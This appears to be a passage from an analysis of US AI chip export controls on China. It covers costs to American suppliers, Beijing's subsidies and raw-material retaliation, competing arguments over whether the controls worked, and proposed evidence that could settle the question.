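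Outside China, renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 some weeks later, a fall of 7%, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. Asian data centres were then looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, so lost Chinese demand may explain some of the fall. A few weeks of prices aren't enough to distinguish that effect from the usual decline in rental prices as chips age.

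### What American suppliers lost

Economists can measure the costs to companies better than the effect on AI, because they can compare the share prices and accounts of companies that the controls hit with those of similar companies that they missed. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues looked at American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. They compared each supplier's share price around the announcement with the price expected from its usual relationship to the market. The suppliers lost about $130 billion of market value in total, and their profits, bank loans and staff numbers then fell.

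The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that the government had not restricted, and the study found no sign that the suppliers replaced them with customers in the United States or friendly countries. These results mostly concern restrictions on named Chinese companies, so they are only indirect evidence about limits on AI chips. A fall in share prices reflects what investors expected in the first days, which may be wrong.

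Lost sales do not seem to have reduced innovation so far. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study of thirty companies that found no such effect. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, and analysts cited by Tom's Hardware expect its share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%. But Nvidia has had more orders than it can fill, so other customers took the factory capacity that Chinese buyers would have used. The lost sales would matter more if demand elsewhere weakened, or if Chinese chipmakers used a protected home market to grow into competitors abroad.

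### Beijing's response

China subsidised chips long before 2022 but has spent more since. In May 2024 it set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Some local governments have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use domestic chips, and China has barred new data centres that receive state money from using foreign ones.

Beijing also limits what private companies buy. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, while H200s sold to Chinese customers may be used only inside China. A company that obeys both rules has almost no use for an H200. The research firm TrendForce expected domestic suppliers to take about half of China's market for advanced AI chips in 2026.

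China can use its control of raw materials to hurt American industry in return. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors. Since August 2023 Chinese exporters have needed licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

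In April 2025 China added export licence requirements for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a Chicago car factory for a week. President Trump's tariffs were the immediate reason for these requirements, so the chip controls are not responsible for all of the resulting harm. In October 2025 China announced much wider rules, including one on foreign-made goods that contain Chinese rare earths.

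Under the truce of November 2025, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November. It did not suspend the April licence requirement, so Chinese officials could still slow deliveries whenever they chose, even if both suspensions were extended. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to keep Washington from committing fully to tighter controls.

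### The case that the controls worked

Supporters argue that the controls have limited China's compute. Chinese companies' share of AI chips has fallen, their own engineers complain of shortages, and Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Supporters also argue that the United States has never properly tried the policy, so a small effect so far doesn't show that strict controls would fail. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H800 and then its H20, get better chips from smugglers, and rent others abroad.

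Models suggest that enforcement matters a great deal. Rhodium Group estimates that the United States will have six times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027 if enforcement stays loose, or twelve times as much if Washington stops smuggling, unregulated renting and H200 sales. IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026. Selling China the B30A, a weaker version of the B300, would reduce that ratio to less than four.

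These are forecasts of compute, and supporters of the controls have less evidence that the missing compute led to worse models. Their best reply is that a test score measures one model, while a compute shortage also limits how many people can use the model and how many experiments its developer can run. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month.

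### The case that they backfired

Critics of the controls note that after four years, China's best models are still only months behind America's, and Moonshot gives its weights away. A delay of half a year achieves little if the aim was to keep dangerous abilities out of Chinese hands. Shortages also pushed Chinese engineers to get more from each chip. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes this as innovation under constraint, and a Brookings article from January 2025 suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress.

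The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won in open competition. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, once developers have rewritten their software for these chips, Nvidia may find the market closed even if Washington lifts the controls.

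The argument about self-reliance is stronger than the one about efficiency, because American companies also have good reason to save compute and can copy whatever Chinese developers publish. CAISI's price comparison fits this view. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than a similar American model on five of seven tests, but it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, which is not what one would expect if scarcity had given DeepSeek a large lead in efficiency. The comparison is only suggestive, since prices also depend on profit margins.

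Chinese chipmakers have won customers at home, but they have not ended the shortage. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented. If Huawei also loses access to foreign memory, its output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. The controls have probably sped up China's progress towards independence in chips, but left it with much less compute in the meantime.

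### Evidence that could separate the two

The limit on renting chips offers a better test than anything since 2022, because it will affect some Chinese developers more than others. Analysts could compare how their release schedules change after February 2027:

effect = (change in months between models for developers that rented abroad) − (change for developers that did not)

American defences against distillation tightened at about the same time, but if they slow both groups equally, comparing the groups cancels out their effect. The comparison will still be rough, because there are few developers and those that lose their foreign chips will compete with the others for domestic ones, which slows both groups. Supporters of the controls will have the evidence they now lack if the developers that rented abroad fall clearly further behind. If those developers keep to their old schedules without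 hidden access to foreign chips, the critics will be right that compute matters less than the US government thinks.

The claim that the controls made China more self-reliant needs different evidence. If the controls sped up Chinese toolmaking, China should have improved faster at making the machines they cover than at making similar ones it could still buy. It would also help to know which chips Chinese companies choose when both governments let them buy freely. If they return to Nvidia, the shift to domestic chips depends on Beijing's orders as much as on Washington's. Beijing has held up H200s in Hong Kong, so that case doesn't show which chips the companies would choose.

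None of these tests would show much about slowing AI worldwide. Chips that Nvidia could not sell to China went to other customers, so the controls moved compute between countries and hardly reduced the total. If the controls made chips cheaper to rent elsewhere, they may have helped American developers go faster. Chinese companies could also copy American models that were ahead of theirs. Under a worldwide limit, there would be no unrestricted developers to copy, so China's quick recovery is a poor guide to how fast developers would get round it.
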